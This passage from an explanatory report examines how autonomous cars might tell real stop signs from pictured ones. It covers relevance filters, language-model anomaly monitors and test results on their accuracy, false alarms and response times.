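| Stop sign | Context | Surface | Light | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected onto leaves | Out of place | Leaves show through | Comes from a projector | Uneven |
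| On a digital billboard | Inside an advertisement | Smooth | Comes from the screen | Flat, as on a real sign |
| On a printed billboard | Inside an advertisement | Smooth | Reflected, as on a real sign | Flat, as on a real sign |
| Metal sign on a truck | On a vehicle | Real | Real | Real |
| Printed on a shirt | On a person | Folds in the cloth | Reflected, but dim at night | Curved with the body |

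Recognizing Weedman's billboard as a picture would have depended almost entirely on the context check. The check would have needed to learn about billboards from its training images, and a network trained mainly on projections on walls and roads might not have. A good context check would also be useful for objects other than signs. In a test by Nassi and colleagues, a standard object detector labelled a person pictured in a bus advertisement as a real pedestrian.

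### Relevance filters

After detecting and tracking a sign, Qualcomm's system also estimates how much of it is hidden and whether it is readable, part of a larger sign, and relevant to the car's route. Lazar and colleagues trained and tested the system on the company's own driving data, which covers more than 60 countries and contains 142 million labelled objects.

The software first uses a lane map to discard signs too far from the car's road. It also discards signs that are more than 100 m ahead or face away. A classifier then predicts whether each remaining sign applies to the car, for instance whether a speed limit is for another lane.

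The published test of relevance compared two versions of the lane check. The first counted a sign as relevant if it stood within 5 m of the nearest lane. The second also required the sign to be inside an area drawn around the lanes, which raised overall accuracy from 71 to 76 per cent. The second version kept 89 per cent of the relevant signs, but 36 per cent of the signs it kept were irrelevant.

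The signs that the lane check discarded are more worrying, because 10 per cent of them were relevant. A car that relied on the check to ignore stop signs would run ten times the risk allowed in the illustration. These figures cover all kinds of sign, so the rate for stop signs could be higher or lower. They also leave out the final classifier, which could remove more irrelevant signs but could not restore relevant ones already discarded.

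The paper does not mention billboards, advertisements, or signs on vehicles or clothing. A tall billboard set well back from the road would probably fail the 5 m test, so the filter might have prevented Weedman's false stops. A poster on a bus shelter could pass it, and so could Carr on the pavement. A truck with a stop sign on its back drives in the lane, so the test would treat its sign as highly relevant.

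The check for signs inside larger panels is more relevant to billboards. Qualcomm built it for cases such as a speed-limit disc printed on an information board. It flags a sign that lies entirely within a larger one in the image if their centres are close together in three dimensions and both face the same way. In the researchers' tests, the check found 99 per cent of such signs, and 99 per cent of its flags were correct.

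If engineers extended this check to billboards, the distance condition could address Torchinsky's worry about a real stop sign in front of a billboard. The sign would appear inside the billboard in the image but would stand several metres nearer. The researchers show examples in which the software correctly separated signs that only seemed to overlap.

Two features would need to change first. The condition on the centres works for a road sign, but a stop sign in the corner of a wide billboard may be several metres from the billboard's centre. The software also keeps the label for as long as it tracks the sign, even if the conditions held in only one frame. This prevents the label from flickering, but a single error could make a car ignore a working stop sign all the way to the junction.

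The 100 m limit is too short for a car to brake gently for a stop sign on a fast road. Lazar and colleagues chose it to give a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) about 3.3 seconds to react to something like a new speed limit. To stop from that speed within 100 m, the car would have to brake at 4.5 m/s², more than twice the gentle rate.

The paper's main result is that the system missed only 0.49 per cent of signs across more than 2,500 hours of driving. This is little evidence about false stops, because a system that stopped for every billboard could have the same miss rate.

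### A language model that watches for odd scenes

A carmaker can also leave the detector as it is and add a monitor, a second system that checks for scenes likely to mislead the car. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues introduced a monitor that uses a language model. They wanted to catch semantic anomalies, such as a stop sign on a billboard, without collecting examples of each kind beforehand.

Their monitor classifies scenes from text descriptions. Twice a second, OWL-ViT, a detector that can find objects described in ordinary language, turns the camera image into a list of phrases such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard". OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 is then prompted to assess whether each object is common on the road, whether it could affect the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The model then labels the scene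 normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

The researchers tested the monitor and two conventional ones in the 16 simulated billboard and poster scenes. One of the conventional monitors, SCOD, estimates how unsure the car's object detector is. The other, based on a measure called Mahalanobis distance, flags images that look different from those of ordinary drives.

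| Monitor | Pictured stop signs flagged | False alarms per observation in ordinary stop-sign scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 7% |
| SCOD | 13% | 6% |

The conventional monitors did badly because a stop sign on a billboard is easy to recognise and looks much like other things beside a road. The language model could use the relation between the sign and the billboard, as long as the description included it. Its result amounts to 15 successes in 16 encounters, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 70 to nearly 100 per cent for the true success rate.

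The monitor would be hard to use because a car could not change its driving at every false alarm. At two observations a second, a false alarm rate of 9 per cent means one every 5.6 seconds on average, though they probably cluster because successive images are similar. In ordinary scenes with traffic lights, the rate was 46 per cent, or almost one a second.

Most of these errors came from OWL-ViT. When the researchers gave the language model perfect descriptions from the simulator, it flagged all 16 pictured signs, and false alarms in ordinary stop-sign scenes fell to 3 per cent, or one every 17 seconds. One of OWL-ViT's errors was to describe a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. A better language model could not reliably correct that mistake, because it would receive only the text description.

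The language model also made mistakes. Given a correct description of a stop sign on a billboard, it once classified the scene as normal on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should recognise and obey stop signs. The monitor was meant to catch this error. The model reversed its answer when the researchers changed the order of the objects in the description.

Such a monitor would probably not have helped with the Burger King sign. If the detector labels a restaurant sign as a stop sign, the language model receives a description of an ordinary stop sign and has nothing to flag. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, the language model monitor flagged only 9 per cent of the object detector's errors, while SCOD flagged 80 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms. A car would need both kinds of monitor to catch both kinds of mistake.

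### Why a later study found much lower rates

Newer methods appear to do far worse on simulated scenes from the same line of research. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) gave the images directly to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures. GPT-4o flagged 12 per cent of the stop-sign anomalies, and the best of their own methods flagged 17 per cent.

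That method compares parts of the current image with parts of images from ordinary drives. It first outlines each object, then uses a vision network to turn the object's appearance into a list of numbers, and flags the object if nothing stored from the ordinary drives is similar enough. A final filter removes very small flagged areas. The method has trouble with stop signs on billboards because ordinary drives contain both stop signs and billboards. Ronecker and colleagues found that stop signs on billboards scored close to normal objects, and suggest that analysing each part separately loses the context that makes the combination odd.

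The 94 per cent and 12 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the studies counted successes differently. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an encounter as a success if the monitor raised at least one alert while the pictured sign was in view. Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately. If a monitor flags 12 per cent of frames and each frame's result is independent of the others, it has a 72 per cent chance of at least one alert in 10 frames and a 92 per cent chance in 20. Real results are not independent, so the chances would be lower, but the same monitor could still score very differently under the two rules.

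Counting by encounter can also count false alarms as detections, since a monitor that raises alerts at random will sometimes raise one while the pictured sign is in view. This probably contributed little to the 94 per cent, because in the same billboard drives the monitor based on Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms in 30 per cent of observations when no anomaly was visible, yet flagged only 31 per cent of the encounters.

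A car needs a correct answer before it has to brake, but neither the encounter rule nor the frame rule fully measures this. The encounter rule counts an alert in the last 10 m as a success, though it comes too late. The frame rule counts a miss even when the billboard is only a few pixels wide and the car may still have plenty of time.

Frame scores show how much a single alert raises the odds that a frame contains a pictured stop sign. GPT-4o flagged 12 per cent of frames with a pictured sign and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of ordinary frames, so its alert multiplies those odds by about four. The researchers' method flagged 17 and 11 per cent, a factor of about 1.5. Both factors are far below the 2,000 in the illustration, and repeated alerts about the same billboard would add less than the first because they are not independent.

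Current models may perform better than these figures. The version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and Ronecker and colleagues suggest that more examples of anomalies in the prompt could have improved its results. They also note that simulated images differ from the real photographs such models learn from. Any model that reads text also brings a new risk, because it can follow misleading words on a sign.

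### Tests on real photographs

Loukas and colleagues used real photographs, including the one of the truck with stop-sign graphics on its back. Like Elhafsi and colleagues, they used OWL-ViT to describe each scene and then asked language models whether it was normal. The four models' stated confidence that the truck scene was an anomaly varied widely.

| Language model | Confidence that the truck was an anomaly |
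|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90% |
| Nemotron 70B | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% |

Size does not explain the differences, because the Nemotron model, which is based on a larger version of the Llama model, has nearly nine times as many parameters but was much less confident. The models also produced the percentages themselves when asked, and the study does not test whether answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time.

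The test was easier than a real drive would be because the researchers gave OWL-ViT a list of phrases to look for, including "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". The detector therefore did not have to work out what was unusual about the truck, and the language model received a description that nearly stated the answer. On a real drive, the list would not include a phrase for a scene that nobody had anticipated.

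All 12 photographs also showed anomalies. A model that labeled every scene anomalous would have scored perfectly, so the study cannot show how often these monitors would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. It mainly shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of language model, even with the same description and prompt.

### Fast checks and slow reasoning

A monitor must also produce its result in time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast check for anything unusual and a slower language model to assess whether it matters.

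The fast check turns the description of the current scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings from ordinary drives. If *e*ₜ is the current embedding and *e*ᵢ a stored one, the anomaly score is

*s* = −max over *i* of (*e*ᵢ · *e*ₜ) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*ₜ|).

The fraction is close to 1 when two scenes have similar meanings, so the score is high only if nothing in the collection resembles the current scene. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 95 per cent of the ordinary scenes fell below it, which means that about one ordinary observation in 20 triggers the slow model.

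They measured how long each part took on a small computer designed for robots or, for the GPT models, over a connection to OpenAI's servers. The table also shows how far a car travels in that time at 35 mph.

| Step | Average time | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT describes the scene | 0.025 s | 0.4 m |
| MPNet, a small language model, computes the embedding | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Mistral, a larger model, computes it instead | 0.32 s | 5 m |
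| GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons about the scene | 3.1 s | 49 m |
| GPT-4 reasons about the scene | 18.9 s | 295 m |

The fast check was also accurate in simulated driving. With Mistral, it flagged 95 per cent of anomalies and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of ordinary cases. With MPNet, it had the same rate of false alarms but flagged only 69 per cent of anomalies. These results combine pictured stop signs, traffic lights on trucks and strange objects such as elephants, so the rate for stop signs alone could be lower. The researchers also used perfect descriptions of the scenes, which removed the source of most of the errors in the 2023 study.

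A version that worked directly from images needed no descriptions but depended heavily on familiar roads. It flagged 86 per cent of anomalies, with 5 per cent false alarms, when its stored collection included the same routes without the anomalies. When the researchers left those routes out, false alarms rose to 57 per cent because the system reacted to unfamiliar scenery. A robotaxi that repeats the same streets might avoid this problem, but a private car on a new road would not.

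Sinha and colleagues designed a planner that calculates several safe courses of action and keeps all of them available while the slow model reasons. They tested this part of the system on drones, not cars. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen, whereas with an earlier planner that ignored the delay it did so in 23 per cent.

A car approaching a possible stop sign at 35 mph can wait 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond and still stop gently if it detects the sign from about 110 m away. At that distance, a real sign is only 14 pixels wide in the illustrative camera's image, so the car may not detect it that early.

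If the car detects the sign later, it has to slow down while it waits, which is a milder form of the same mistake if the sign is on a billboard. Slowing at 1 m/s² for 3.1 seconds reduces its speed by about 7 mph, which most drivers behind it could handle. If the car waited for GPT-4 in the same way, it would come to a complete stop about three seconds before the answer arrived.
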